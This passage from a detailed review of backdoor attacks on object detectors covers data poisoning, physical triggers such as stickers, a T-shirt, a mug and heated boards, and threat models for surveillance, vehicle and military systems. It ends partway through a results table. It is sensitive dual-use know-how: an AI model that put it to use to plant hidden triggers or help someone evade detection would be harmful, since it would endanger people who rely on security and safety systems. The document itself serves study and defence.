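For disappearance attacks, two measurements need only the backdoored detector and some marked objects. The first is the share of marked objects for which the RPN still supplies a proposal with an IoU of at least 0.5. If that share is close to normal, the RPN is not causing the disappearances. The second tests whether the head recognises marked objects when given their annotated boxes instead of the RPN's proposals. If it recognises objects that the full detector missed, the proposals are at fault. If it still classifies them as background, replacing the RPN alone would not restore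 the detections.

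## Can the same method make objects vanish or appear?

An attacker can do both by editing the annotations differently. To create an object, the attacker adds a box around the trigger. To hide one, the attacker deletes the box of a marked object. Chan and colleagues tried both on Faster R-CNN, with "person" as the class to create or hide:

| | Generation | Disappearance |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 10% | 20% |
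| Width of the chessboard trigger | 9 pixels | 29 pixels |
| Success on PASCAL VOC | 98.1% (VOC 2007) | 67.3% (VOC 2007 and 2012) |
| Success on COCO | 95.4% | 80.0% |
| Success after fine-tuning on clean VOC images | 93.8% | 63.0% |

Generation worked better with half the poisoned images and a much smaller trigger.

### Adding a box

To make objects appear, Chan and colleagues pasted the chessboard at a random place in the image and added a "person" box of 30 by 60 pixels centred on it, leaving all the other annotations correct. The new box gives both stages matching labels, since nearby anchors count as "object" in the RPN and nearby proposals count as "person" in the head. The clean images contain few chessboards, so they hardly contradict these labels. The detector can learn to recognise the chessboard as a person much as it learns any other object.

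The false "person" detections had an average confidence above 0.95. With "sheep" as the class, the success rate was 98.7%, so the attack does not depend on how common the class is.

### Deleting a box

To make people disappear, Chan and colleagues put a chessboard trigger on every person in the poisoned images and deleted those people's boxes. They counted a person as vanished if the confidence fell below 0.5. The average confidence was above 0.75 without the trigger and below 0.22 for the people who vanished, so the detector often still produced a weak "person" box.

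In the detection head, making an object vanish is misclassification with "background" as the target class, so the loss for a marked object's proposals becomes −log p, where p is the predicted probability of "background". In the earlier invented example, the unmarked car scored 94% for "car" and 5% for "background". After training, adding the trigger would change those scores to about 2% and 96%. The program never reports the background score, so the car would go undetected.

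However, background is harder to teach as a target class. According to Dunnett and colleagues, this is because a detector makes so many background predictions that the few on marked objects contribute little to the total.

PyTorch's sampling rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the head receives 2,000 proposals in training, of which 30 match the marked car and 70 match other objects. The program samples 512 of them, including up to 128 that match an annotated object. If the attacker renames the car, all 100 matching proposals fit within that limit, and all 30 false labels enter the loss. If the attacker deletes the car's box, its 30 proposals join 1,900 others in the background pool. The program draws 442 proposals from that pool, including on average about seven of the 30. The false labels then make up 1.4% of the sample instead of 5.9%.

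Other results are consistent with this. When Chan and colleagues tried to hide sheep instead of people, the success rate was only 37.2%. They attribute this to the small number of sheep in the dataset. The poisoning rate was also just 1%, since only images with sheep can carry the attack. In a 2026 attack on the transformer detector DETR, Liu and colleagues poisoned 30% of the images for misclassification and 70% for disappearance.

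### Boxes of zero size

Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, tried to hide any object that carries the trigger, whereas Chan and colleagues hid one chosen class. They put a white patch in the middle of randomly selected objects, shrank the annotated boxes of those objects to zero size and used a poisoning rate of 5%. Zhang and Liang used the same settings in later experiments.

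They argue that people would overlook the change because annotators often miss objects in busy images. That is a fair argument for deleted boxes, but a box with no area is easier to catch because a one-line check of the annotation file would find it.

On COCO images with a patch on every object, a clean Faster R-CNN scored 35.2 mAP and the backdoored one scored 10.6. On images without patches, the backdoor lowered mAP by only half a point. Luo and colleagues concluded that the backdoored detector was missing the patched objects, but they did not count how many it missed.

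### Correct annotations

Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, did not change the annotations. To make objects disappear, they scattered patches of random noise over the background of the training images, outside every annotated box. The annotations remain correct because the patches are not objects. The detector learns to associate the noise with background, so a patch later placed on a person should make it treat the person as background too.

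The object-generation attack put the patch in the middle of every hair dryer in the training set. The detector learned to associate the patch with hair dryers and detected one when the patch appeared on an empty background.

On Faster R-CNN, generation succeeded in 91.9% of cases and disappearance in 77.0%. The same patches produced these effects in at most 2.5% of cases on a clean detector. The two attacks used very different amounts of poisoned data. For generation, Cheng and colleagues marked every hair dryer in COCO, which altered only 0.16% of the images, or about 190, because hair dryers are so rare. For disappearance, they altered every training image, with five patches in each. The abstract's figure of more than 92% success at a 5% poisoning rate matches their tests on YOLOv3, not Faster R-CNN.

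A reviewer who compares labels with images would find no errors in such a dataset, but would almost certainly notice five squares of noise in each of 118,000 photographs. The attack probably needs so many patches partly because the head already classifies most of the background correctly. A patch on a plain wall therefore does little to reduce the loss, so training does little to make the head rely on it.

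Cheng and colleagues suspect that background is the easier association to learn, because disappearance worked well after one pass through the data while generation took longer. But the disappearance data contains far more triggers per pass than the hair dryer data, so the comparison is weak evidence about which is easier.

The hair dryer attack may also have made the detector worse at finding hair dryers without the patch, because every hair dryer in training carried one. This would barely change the published mAP, which averages over 80 classes, so a loss of 8 points in one class lowers it by only 0.1.

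### The 2026 re-test

Dunnett and colleagues tested both methods on the same Faster R-CNN and COCO images, along with two variants of their own. One deletes the boxes instead of shrinking them to zero, and the other scatters background patches of random sizes. They counted a marked object as vanished if the detector no longer output its correct class with an IoU of at least 0.5. The clean detector's mAP was 37.0.

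| Attack | mAP on clean images | Marked objects that vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, boxes of zero size | 20.4 | 44.4% |
| The same with deleted boxes | 36.6 | 39.7% |
| Cheng and colleagues, one patch size | 35.7 | 38.2% |
| The same with random patch sizes | 35.1 | 61.9% |
| BadDet+ | 36.1 | 98.5% |

BadDet+ uses "background" as the new label and penalizes the correct class as described earlier, so the attacker must control training. It was the only one of the five to hide nearly all the marked objects.

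Patch size explains much of the poor result for Cheng and colleagues' method. They trained and tested with a patch of one fixed size. Dunnett and colleagues got 61.8% under those conditions, but 38.2% when they scaled the patch to each object. Training with random sizes removed the difference.

On the Mapillary traffic signs, the gap was even wider. BadDet+ hid 94.9% of marked signs from Faster R-CNN with fixed trigger positions and 89.4% with random ones, while lowering clean mAP by less than two points. Deleting boxes hid about 4% in both cases, and using zero-size boxes hid 4.0% and 0.0%. The 0.0% result suggests that ordinary detection failures did not inflate these rates, since any marked sign the detector missed would have counted as a success. When the poisoning rate was raised, the clean accuracy of the two data-only methods collapsed before they came near BadDet+.

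These figures are compatible with the 80.0% that Chan and colleagues reported for people in COCO. Chan and colleagues hid only the most common class and marked every person in a poisoned image. They also counted a person as vanished if the confidence score was below 0.5. Dunnett and colleagues probably used PyTorch's default threshold of 0.05. If so, a person whose score fell from 0.75 to 0.15 would count as vanished in Chan's study but not in Dunnett's.

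Raw success rates also make misclassification look easier than it is. In the COCO test described earlier, relabelling alone added the false label to almost every marked object but removed the correct one from only about 55%. The fair comparison is between that 55% and the 38% to 62% for disappearance without the penalty. Hiding an object is harder than adding a label because the attacker must suppress the correct class in all the proposals that cover the object, rather than get the false label onto just one.

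Dunnett and colleagues conclude that an attacker must control training to make objects disappear. Their results support this for Faster R-CNN but not for DINO, where zero-size boxes hid 97.9% of marked objects on COCO and deleted boxes hid 94.4% of signs with fixed triggers. DINO also treats most of its predictions as background, so dilution alone cannot explain why Faster R-CNN resists these attacks.

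### Why a fall in mAP looked like disappearance

Luo and colleagues judged their attack by mAP on triggered images, but a low mAP can make an attack look successful even when the detector still finds most of the marked objects. Dunnett and colleagues measured both mAP and the share of marked objects still detected, using the same Faster R-CNN. Under Luo's attack, mAP fell to 3.75, but more than half of the marked objects were still detected. Under BadDet+, mAP was 0.07 and almost all the objects disappeared.

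For example, suppose a test image shows ten people. The detector finds all ten with a confidence of 0.6, but it also outputs 20 phantom boxes with a confidence of 0.9. The phantom boxes come first when ranked by confidence, so precision never rises above 10/30, and the average precision for "person" is about 33% instead of 100%. If the ten correct boxes are also slightly misplaced, with an IoU of 0.62, they count at the thresholds of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 but fail at the other seven that COCO uses. This lowers the average precision to about 10%, even though the detector still finds all ten people.

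The detectors trained on zero-size boxes had faults of this kind, and Dunnett and colleagues suspect that the boxes caused them. The reason could be the RPN's rule that every annotated box gets at least one "object" anchor. A box without area has an IoU of 0 with every anchor, so all the anchors tie for best match, and a program that applies the rule literally would label many background anchors as objects. This would also explain why the clean mAP of Faster R-CNN fell so far with zero-size boxes but hardly at all with deleted ones, while FCOS and DINO, which have no RPN, showed no such drop.

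It is less clear why Luo and colleagues saw almost no loss on clean images with the same method. Their software may have handled such boxes differently. The poisoning rates may also have differed, since Dunnett and colleagues give the original rate as 25% but Luo and colleagues state 5%.

### Disabling detection across the whole scene

The attacks described so far affect objects at or near the trigger. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built two backdoors in which one trigger anywhere in the image disables the detector altogether. The attacker controls training and changes the loss but not the annotations.

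SPONGE and BLINDING both manipulate the objectness scores. SPONGE raises them. It also raises the class scores, so that more false boxes pass the confidence threshold, and shrinks the boxes, so that they overlap less and NMS deletes fewer of them. BLINDING lowers the objectness scores and spreads each box's probability evenly over the classes. With 80 classes and background, each gets about 1.2%, which is below PyTorch's default threshold of 5%.

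The trigger covered 1/64 of the image. The mAP of Faster R-CNN on triggered images was:

| | COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean detector | 33.2 | 46.6 |
| SPONGE | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| BLINDING | 6.6 | 11.1 |

Both backdoors lowered performance on clean images by less than two points. The trigger's effect on distant parts of the image is plausible because this Faster R-CNN used a ResNet-50 backbone, which, like YOLOv3's, is much deeper than VGG-16.

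SPONGE also slows the detector because NMS has to compare far more boxes. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, the time to process one COCO image rose from 77 to 754 milliseconds.

mAP is a reasonable measure for SPONGE, which aims to produce false boxes. For BLINDING, it has the same weakness as in the earlier work. Zhang and colleagues infer from the low score that the detector missed most objects, but they give no count. The effect is reproducible. Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 18 Faster R-CNNs with each of the two backdoors on each dataset, and all had an mAP below 5% on triggered images at an IoU threshold of 0.5. They discarded the attempts that did not reach this level, so their work does not show how often the attack succeeds.

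### An intruder alarm, a weapon search and a vehicle

For an intruder alarm, disappearance matters most. The intruder has to stay hidden in nearly every frame, so a backdoor that hides 40% of marked objects is of little use, while one that hides 98% is a serious threat. Generation can only cause false alarms, though an attacker could repeat them until the guards stop responding. Guards would notice SPONGE on the monitor, but a successful disappearance attack shows them an empty yard with no boxes, which is what they expect to see.

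A weapon search is different because the detector also labels the harmless objects in a bag. A knife reported as an umbrella gets through as easily as one the detector misses, as long as the detector does not also report a knife. The attacker can therefore use either misclassification or disappearance, and both depend on suppressing the correct label. False detections mainly delay the staff, who can open the bag and look.

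Both missed and phantom objects can make a vehicle crash. Chan and colleagues give the example of a car that hits a pedestrian it failed to detect, and Cheng and colleagues that of a car that rolls over on a motorway after braking or swerving for a person who is not there. Missing a pedestrian is probably the deadlier error, but a phantom one is far easier to cause, because the attacker needs only altered data and a trigger a few pixels wide. Delay is also dangerous, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 2.3 metres in the 77 milliseconds that the clean detector takes to process an image, and about 23 metres in the 754 milliseconds it takes under SPONGE.

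## Which triggers work, and do they work in front of a real camera?

Almost all the results so far come from triggers that researchers pasted into image files. An attacker usually cannot edit a street camera's images, so the trigger has to be a physical object that still resembles the training pattern after the camera captures it from some distance, at some angle and in some light. *BadNets* showed with a photograph of a Post-it note that a physical trigger can work, but it did not show how often it does.

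The main kinds of trigger make different demands on the detector:

| Trigger | What the detector has to learn | Use in a physical scene |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch or sticker | One flat pattern at many sizes, angles and brightness levels | Possible if the attacker can reach the object |
| Everyday object, such as a mug | A solid shape from every side | Possible, but similar objects may set it off |
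| Clothing | A pattern that folds, moves and disappears when the wearer turns round | Possible, usually from one side only |
| Two ordinary objects that overlap | A relation between two boxes | Possible with nothing to make, but it also happens by accident |
| Near-invisible change to the pixels | A faint texture, often across the whole image | Hardly possible without access to the image file or video stream |
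| Heat pattern | A patch of a certain brightness in an infrared image | Possible, for infrared cameras only |

### AnywhereDoor: hundreds of effects from one backdoor

In the attacks described so far, the attacker fixes the effect before training. Lu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *AnywhereDoor*, built a backdoor whose effect the attacker chooses at the moment of use. The attacker controls training and distributes the finished detector, for example through a model library. Later, the attacker adds a faint pattern to an image, and the choice of pattern decides what the detector does:

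- It misses every object, or only those of one chosen class.
- It gives every object a wrong class, or reports one chosen class as another.
- It reports extra objects that do not exist.

With the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a backdoor can have 403 different effects: 20 × 19 = 380 ways to turn one class into another, 20 ways to hide a single class, and three effects on the whole image. (Lu and colleagues count 384 because they use 19 × 19 pairs.) Teaching the detector a separate trigger for each effect works badly. When they tried this on Faster R-CNN, turning one class into another succeeded in only 9.7% of cases.

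Their solution is to split every effect into removing and adding. The attacker fills in two lists, one of classes to remove and one of classes to add, each with an entry for every class. To turn people into bottles, the attacker marks "person" in the first list and "bottle" in the second. A small network, the trigger generator, converts each list into a pattern and adds the two patterns together. The detector then has to learn only 21 patterns for removing, 21 for adding and the way they combine. The generator and the detector train together on the detector's ordinary loss, so training determines the patterns, whereas Chan and colleagues picked their chessboard in advance.

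### Why the pattern repeats across the image

A pattern that stretches once across an image suits an image classifier, which processes the whole image at once. In a two-stage detector, each proposal would contain a different fragment of the pattern, and a small proposal might contain very little.

Lu and colleagues generate a small tile instead and repeat it in both directions until it covers the image:

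x′ = clip(x + δ)

Here δ is the tiled pattern, which changes no pixel by more than a small limit ε, and "clip" keeps pixel values within the valid brightness range. Any crop at least as large as the tile contains every part of it, though the parts may be out of order. A crop about twice as wide and high always contains a whole copy. If the tile were 30 pixels wide and high, every proposal at least 59 pixels wide and high would contain one. Tiling also removes the problem of distance that weakened Chan and colleagues' global attack, because the trigger covers every object.

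Lu and colleagues then left out the tiling, using Faster R-CNN on VOC, and this mainly weakened the effects aimed at one class. This is probably because the head only has to detect that some trigger is present to hide everything, but has to distinguish one faint pattern from many similar ones inside each proposal to hide only the buses.

The class-specific effects also depended on how often each class appeared in the poisoned images. VOC contains 21 times as many people as buses, and the most frequent classes were the hardest to manipulate. Lu and colleagues therefore chose the poisoned images to include more examples of the frequent classes.

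The results for Faster R-CNN were, in per cent:

| | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| mAP on clean images, clean detector | 55.9 | 31.9 |
| mAP on clean images, backdoored detector | 53.1 | 29.2 |
| Success: hide all objects | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Success: hide one class | 86.2 | 54.1 |
| Success: misclassify all objects | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| Success: turn one class into another | 80.6 | 58.0 |
| Success: add false objects | 88.8 | 98.1 |

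The class-specific figures are averages over all possible class choices. They are much lower on COCO, where 80 classes allow 6,320 pairs. Even so, a single Faster R-CNN produced all these effects while losing less than three points of mAP.

Cropping gave no protection once the trigger was tiled. YOLOv3, the one-stage detector in the comparison, was harder to control. Attempts to turn one class into another succeeded in 52.2% of cases on VOC and 31.4% on COCO. YOLOv3 was also the less accurate detector before the attack, so the number of stages may explain little of the difference.

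### Faint patterns and cameras

AnywhereDoor's pattern must cover the whole image, which a sticker cannot do. Lu and colleagues suggest adding the pattern to live video, which requires access to the stream between the camera and the detector. Someone with that access could often replace the picture altogether, although a guard would find a faint pattern harder to notice. Dunnett and colleagues object that the attack comes with no practical way to deploy it.

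The pattern still worked after a median filter, which smooths out small details, and the success rate for hiding one class on VOC rose from 86.2% to 92.5%. But this was a digital test. Paint, paper, shadows and camera noise can change a surface far more than a faint pattern does, which is why Liu and colleagues argue for clearly visible triggers.

Their experiments with DETR also show that an overly faint trigger can produce a misleading success rate. When they trained the detector with very weak patterns, the attack seemed to work almost anywhere in the image. But the detector labelled only 40% to 60% of objects in clean images correctly, compared with more than 90% for a clean detector. It had failed to find the pattern and had learned to report ordinary objects as the target class, which accounted for much of the apparent success. The faint chessboard used by Chan and colleagues did not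 have this problem, presumably because Faster R-CNN could still detect it.

### Stickers on real traffic signs

*On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examines the gap between digital and physical triggers. The researchers filmed real traffic signs with triggers attached. In their videos, a backdoored detector mislabels cars as motorcycles and eight kinds of sign, including stop, give way and 80 km/h, as 110 km/h limits. Other videos on the project's website, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, show five kinds of sign going undetected.

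Dunnett and colleagues report that detectors trained on digitally added triggers respond less reliably to real ones. Doan and colleagues address this with Morph, which puts pictures of real triggers into the training data. It divides a training image into a grid and pastes objects, some of them carrying the trigger, from a separate collection into empty cells. The training examples then include the shading and perspective of a photographed trigger. However, the attacker has to build the collection first and needs training scenes with enough empty space.

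*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) describes another remedy, which is to simulate the effects of a real camera. The attacker scales the trigger with the object, as distance would, and trains the detector with the image noise it handles worst. This requires control over training.

Doan and colleagues' photographs became a test set, the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset. Dunnett and colleagues used it in January 2026 to test detectors that they had trained on the Mapillary signs with digital blue squares. The real signs carry the trigger high, low or in both places. One group of detectors trained with the squares in the matching places, the other with squares at random positions, and both faced the same physical signs. For Faster R-CNN, the results were, in per cent:

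| | ASR, fixed in training | TDR, fixed in training | ASR, random in training | TDR, random in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet+ | 89.8 | 26.8 | 85.8 | 28.8 |
| Relabelling alone | 94.1 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Morph | 75.7 | 84.0 | 49.8 | 90.4 |

Relabelling alone produced the false label on nearly every physical sign, about as often as on the digital ones. It also left the correct label in place on nearly every sign, so at most 1% of signs can have had their label replaced.

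With BadDet+, which penalises the correct label during training, the false label replaced the correct one on between 63% (ASR minus TDR) and 73% (100% minus TDR) of the physical signs with fixed positions. The correct label survived on 26.8% of these signs, compared with only 4.1% in the digital test with fixed positions. Moving to real stickers hardly affected whether the false label appeared, but it made the correct one much harder to suppress.

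A weaker trigger signal would have this effect, as in the earlier example of the half-strength trigger. Size may also contribute, because Dunnett and colleagues kept the digital squares between 4 and 24 pixels, and a sticker on a nearby sign could appear larger than any square in training.

Morph did worse than plain relabelling on the dataset that Morph's inventors had collected. The test was not quite fair to Morph, because Dunnett and colleagues had to transfer it to the Mapillary images, which may suit its grid badly. Morph did work as designed in one respect, since its ASR was higher on the physical signs than on the digital ones for all four detectors and both kinds of training. The ASR of relabelling alone fell by 12 to 15 points on FCOS, DINO and YOLOv5 when the positions were fixed, and by less than two on Faster R-CNN.

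Disappearance lost more in the move to real signs. The share of physical signs that vanished from Faster R-CNN was:

| | Fixed in training | Random in training |
|---|---|---|
| BadDet+ | 62.0% | 63.2% |
| Morph | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| Boxes of zero size | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Deleted boxes | 0.5% | 0.6% |

BadDet+ hid 94.9% and 89.4% of the digital signs. The methods that only alter data still failed against Faster R-CNN, but one of them, deleting boxes, hid 70% to 72% of the physical signs from the DINO detector.

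These tables don't include results from a clean detector on the same photographs. The disappearance rates of about 0.5% make up for this, because they show that a sticker alone hardly ever hides a sign. But there is no comparable rate for misclassification to show how often a blue square causes the false label without a backdoor.

### A T-shirt on video

Clothing is harder for a detector to learn than a sticker because it folds and moves. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the T-shirt attack described earlier, which is meant to make the detector miss the wearer. The trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50. Volunteers wore it in 552 training images, less than 4% of the training data.

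The researchers then used a phone to film test videos of wearers who did not appear in the training images. They counted the attack as successful in a frame if the detector produced no box with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the wearer. The table shows the percentage of successful frames, averaged over the videos of each scene. YOLOv4 is a one-stage detector.

| Scene | Distance | Faster R-CNN, altered data only | Faster R-CNN, controlled training | YOLOv4, altered data only |
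|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors (3 videos) | 1–2 m | 4.0 | 89.2 | 94.7 |
| Corridor, partly backlit (1) | up to 5 m | 1.6 | 98.7 | 100 |
| Camera moving round the wearer (1) | up to 1 m | 3.8 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| Open air (5) | up to 7 m | 5.3 | 95.0 | 99.4 |
| Car park entrance (3) | up to 8 m | 58.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Basketball court, over ten people (3) | 1–10 m | 3.0 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| All 16 videos | | 14.3 | 94.0 | 98.6 |

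Altered data alone rarely hides the wearer from Faster R-CNN, but the car park is an exception. The attack succeeded there in 89% and 81% of frames in two videos, but in 5% of frames in the third, under similar conditions. The wearers walked up a dark ramp towards the light, so a clean detector might have missed some of them too. The published figures for Faster R-CNN do not include a clean detector's results on these videos.

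When the attacker controlled training, Faster R-CNN was nearly as vulnerable as YOLOv4. Angle mattered somewhat. In the open air, the attack had success rates of 95% and 100% in the two videos where the wearer faced the camera throughout, and 90% in the one where the wearer turned by up to 90 degrees. Ma and colleagues consider distance and lighting the most important factors because both affect how clearly the camera captures the shirt. The success rate was lowest on the basketball court, where distances were greatest.

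Even if the attack hid the person in 88.5% of frames, the detector would still find them in about seven of the 60 frames filmed each second, which is enough to set off an alarm that needs only one detection.

The shirt also works only while the bear is visible. In one video, the wearer walked away from the camera, and the detector missed them in only 5 of 661 frames. In other videos, the wearer turned all the way around, yet the attack's success rate is still 100% for some detectors, so Ma and colleagues presumably left out the frames without the bear. A second camera behind the wearer would therefore be a simple safeguard against this shirt.

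Ma and colleagues also tested whether similar clothes set off the backdoor, which few studies do. Their training images included correctly annotated people in black and yellow shirts with the same bear, and the detector learned to ignore the bear shirt in other colours, including two absent from training. The training images included no blue shirts with other pictures. When the team tested three such shirts, two hid their wearers in less than 1% of frames, but the third did so in 14.5%. A common garment could reveal the backdoor by accident unless the attacker prepares enough counterexamples.

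Variety in the poisoned images also mattered. When Ma and colleagues added 50 images with poor light or long distances, for a total of 552, the average attack success rate on YOLOv3 rose from 85.9% to 97.9%. In one of the basketball court videos, it rose from 58% to 100%.

An earlier T-shirt attack, *TransCAB* (2022), left all the annotations correct. Its abstract reports success rates above 90% on four detectors, including Faster R-CNN, with only 0.14% of the data poisoned. But Ma and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *TransCAB*, write that at a small poisoning rate it works only on one-stage detectors, so the claim about Faster R-CNN deserves little weight. They also write that resizing the images twice at random is enough to stop the attack.

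### A mug from several angles

Unlike a print on a T-shirt, a solid object looks different from every direction. So in *DETOUR*, from April 2026, Liu and colleagues photographed their trigger, a mug, from several angles by moving the camera around it. During training, they pasted one of these views into each poisoned image at a random size and position.

They compared the mug with a flat patch that always sat in the top-left corner during training. Both were 50 pixels wide in the test. The figures are success rates in per cent, first in the corner and then averaged over positions across the whole image:

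| | Patch, corner | Patch, all positions | Mug, corner | Mug, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassify every object | 85.2 | 4.5 | 84.7 | 82.6 |
| Hide every object | 96.7 | 16.2 | 97.7 | 90.6 |

With the mug enlarged to 70 pixels, the averages over all positions were 78.5% and 85.2%. Varying the trigger in training evidently removes the dependence on position and size.

The paper's evidence on viewing angles is weaker than its emphasis on practical attacks suggests. For each position, Liu and colleagues picked one view of the mug at random, apparently from the same photographs they had used in training. They reported results for all angles combined, so we don't know the success rate at any particular angle, such as 60 degrees to one side. The test images were also composites, and the mug's lighting and focus didn't match the scene's. Measuring how much that matters would require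 filming the mug in a real scene.

All these results are for DETR. Its transformer combines information from the whole image, which helps a mug in one corner affect an object in another. In Faster R-CNN, a distant mug would probably be limited in the same way as the distant chessboard in the global attack, but a mug in a person's hand would not.

An everyday trigger has the same problem as the blue T-shirt. COCO has a class for cups, and cups are common in offices. A test with other mugs would show whether the detector had learned to respond to this particular mug or to any mug.

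### Two objects that overlap

An attacker can also use a combination of objects as the trigger. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 attack that made the detector label a person holding an umbrella as a traffic light. *Phantom*, published at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, uses the overlap between two objects as the trigger, so neither has to carry a special pattern. When a person and a car overlap by more than a set IoU, the detector misclassifies or misses the person.

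The detector has to learn a relation between two boxes. For misclassification, the attacker adds a false box that overlaps the victim's real one in the poisoned images. An extra loss trains the detector to be most confident in the trigger object, then the victim, then the false class. This ranking determines which of the overlapping boxes survive NMS. The attacker must control training to add the extra loss.

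In outdoor demonstrations with real cars and pedestrians, the detector labelled a person beside a car as a pizza and, in another case, missed the person. The paper describes the disappearance as stable across viewpoints and distances, but gives no measured distances, angles or success rates for these scenes. It also says that the attack is very sensitive to the trigger object's size and position, which seems to conflict with the claim of stability.

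The measured results come from standard datasets. On four versions of YOLO between 8 and 12, all one-stage detectors, misclassification succeeded in 81.5% to 89.2% of cases on COCO and 90.7% to 98.0% on VOC. The attack fails on DETR, which has no NMS. In Faster R-CNN, a car's box would not delete a person's box because the final NMS runs separately for each class, so the attack would have to lower the person's own score or exploit the RPN's earlier round of NMS.

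*CIS-BA* (2025) also uses the interaction between objects as a trigger and reports success rates above 98% for misclassification and disappearance with a single trigger under complex conditions. Such triggers appeal to attackers because they need no preparation at the scene. But if the attacker chooses a common combination, such as a person standing beside a car, the backdoor will often activate unintentionally, and an operator who tests the detector on ordinary street scenes may notice.

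### Heat patterns for infrared cameras

A coloured sticker is of little use against a thermal camera, which records heat as shades of grey. In *Physical Backdoor* (2024), Yin, Lou and colleagues built a trigger for such cameras by putting an electric heater behind a signboard, for less than $5. They first measured how temperature translates into brightness in the infrared image, so that they could paste grey blocks of the right brightness into the training images and reproduce them later by heating the board. To plant the backdoor, the attacker only has to alter the training data.

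A thermal image has only one channel and little texture, so the detector has less to learn from than in a colour image. But temperature lets the attacker control the backdoor in ways that a printed sticker doesn't. In one version of the attack, the backdoor works only within a certain temperature range, so the attacker can switch it on and off without touching the object. In another version, the board affects all objects of one class within a radius set by its temperature. A large radius noticeably reduces accuracy on clean images.

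For the physical tests, Yin and colleagues drove an infrared camera through a car park with triggers beside some of the parked cars. They also filmed from the roadside, both in the car park and at a junction. The attacks made the detector miss cars or misclassify them, with an average success rate of over 96%.

That average does not show how well the attack works on two-stage detectors. In the digital tests, the attack was weaker on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. Yin and colleagues attribute this to Faster R-CNN's proposals, which vary in size and so capture the trigger differently each time. Lu and colleagues solved a similar problem by tiling the trigger, but a heated board beside a car cannot be repeated across the scene.

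## Who could plant such a backdoor in a surveillance or military system?

A trigger may cost only a few dollars, and anyone can carry one past a camera. Planting the backdoor is harder because the attacker needs some control over the training data, the training process or the finished weights. Those who publish datasets, label images, train the detector or supply pretrained weights usually have that control. The damage each could do depends on how the operator builds and checks the system.

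### A ship-surveillance system with two-stage detectors

Military and security organisations rarely publish which detectors they use, but Skylight, a free civilian platform for monitoring ships from satellites, is well documented. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (Beukema, Bastani and colleagues, 2023, later updated with figures from April 2025) describes its four models. Three combine newer backbones with the head of a Faster R-CNN. One of these works on radar images from Sentinel-1, and the other two work on optical images from Sentinel-2 and Landsat. Skylight's *Machine Learning Model* describes the radar model as a two-stage detector with an RPN and a classification head.

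In one week of April 2025, these three models detected about 149,000 vessels. Skylight then had users in 308 organisations and more than 60 countries. According to Skylight's *First Real-Time System for Detecting Ships in Public Optical Imagery Globally*, the UK's Marine Management Organisation uses the Sentinel-2 detections to watch British overseas territories for dark vessels, which do not broadcast their position. Skylight also reports that its detections supported a record illegal-fishing seizure in Panama. The Defense Innovation Unit, part of the US Defense Department, helped pay for the models, and two members of the Ghana Navy helped annotate the images.

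There is no sign that anyone has tampered with Skylight, and a physical trigger would be hard to use against it. Each Sentinel pixel covers about 10 metres of sea. The smallest chessboard trigger Chan and colleagues tested was five pixels wide, which would be about 50 metres at this resolution. Many of the fishing vessels that interest the British analysts are only 20 to 60 metres long.

Skylight also has maritime experts test each new model on fresh images for months before its release. Users can judge every detection from a small picture, and the platform matches detections with the position signals that most ships broadcast. These checks are better at exposing false detections than missed vessels. If a backdoor hid a dark vessel, users would receive no picture of it, and the vessel would not be broadcasting its position. Another satellite might still reveal it, especially because Skylight's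 fourth model looks for lights at night and does not use Faster R-CNN.

### Poisoning a public dataset

To plant a backdoor through a dataset, an attacker has to publish one or get altered images into an existing one, and then hope that the intended victim trains on it. The victim can inspect the data, compare the files with a trusted earlier copy, or mix in data from other sources.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how exposed their systems were. Only 6.6% said their training data was publicly accessible, while 71.6% said outsiders had no access to it. But data can be public before a company collects it. About 30% of respondents used no public data, 20% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources, and up to 30% took more than three tenths.

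Grosse and colleagues compared these survey answers with 32 backdoor papers, 20 of which assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. That range was the least common among respondents for the share of public data they used. Most used either very little public data or a lot.

The public share is also only an upper limit on what one attacker can alter. Suppose half of a company's training images are public and the attacker wants to poison 30% of the total. The attacker must then alter 60% of the public images. If these come from six datasets of equal size, the attacker has to control almost four of them.

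Grosse and colleagues also found that only 4.7% of respondents let outsiders access both the training data and the inputs of the finished system, the access a backdoor attack usually requires. This figure understates the risk for surveillance cameras, because anyone who walks past one supplies an input. The survey covered many industries, including healthcare and car making, and did not single out object detectors or military systems.

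### TNO's test on military vehicles

Researchers at the Dutch organisation TNO tested how well poisoned data works against a military detector. They argue that armed forces are increasingly adopting public datasets and pretrained models because developing a detector without them is slow and sometimes impossible. They also assume that nobody checks every image in a large public dataset by hand.

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) built their own dataset, MilCivVeh, for *AutoDetect* because few military datasets are available. It contains 1,456 images from public online sources, with 2,438 annotated objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks.

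They then modified the global misclassification attack from *BadDet*. They replaced the chessboard with a colourful patch, made it less transparent (α = 0.8 instead of 0.5) and placed it in the top-left corner of the image. They labelled every object in a poisoned image "military truck". The team fine-tuned two one-stage detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10m, from pretrained weights.

The table gives the lowest and highest results, in per cent, over nine patch sizes from 10 to 50 pixels. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

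| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0 | not given | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30 | 17.3–28.9 | 77.4–86.0 |
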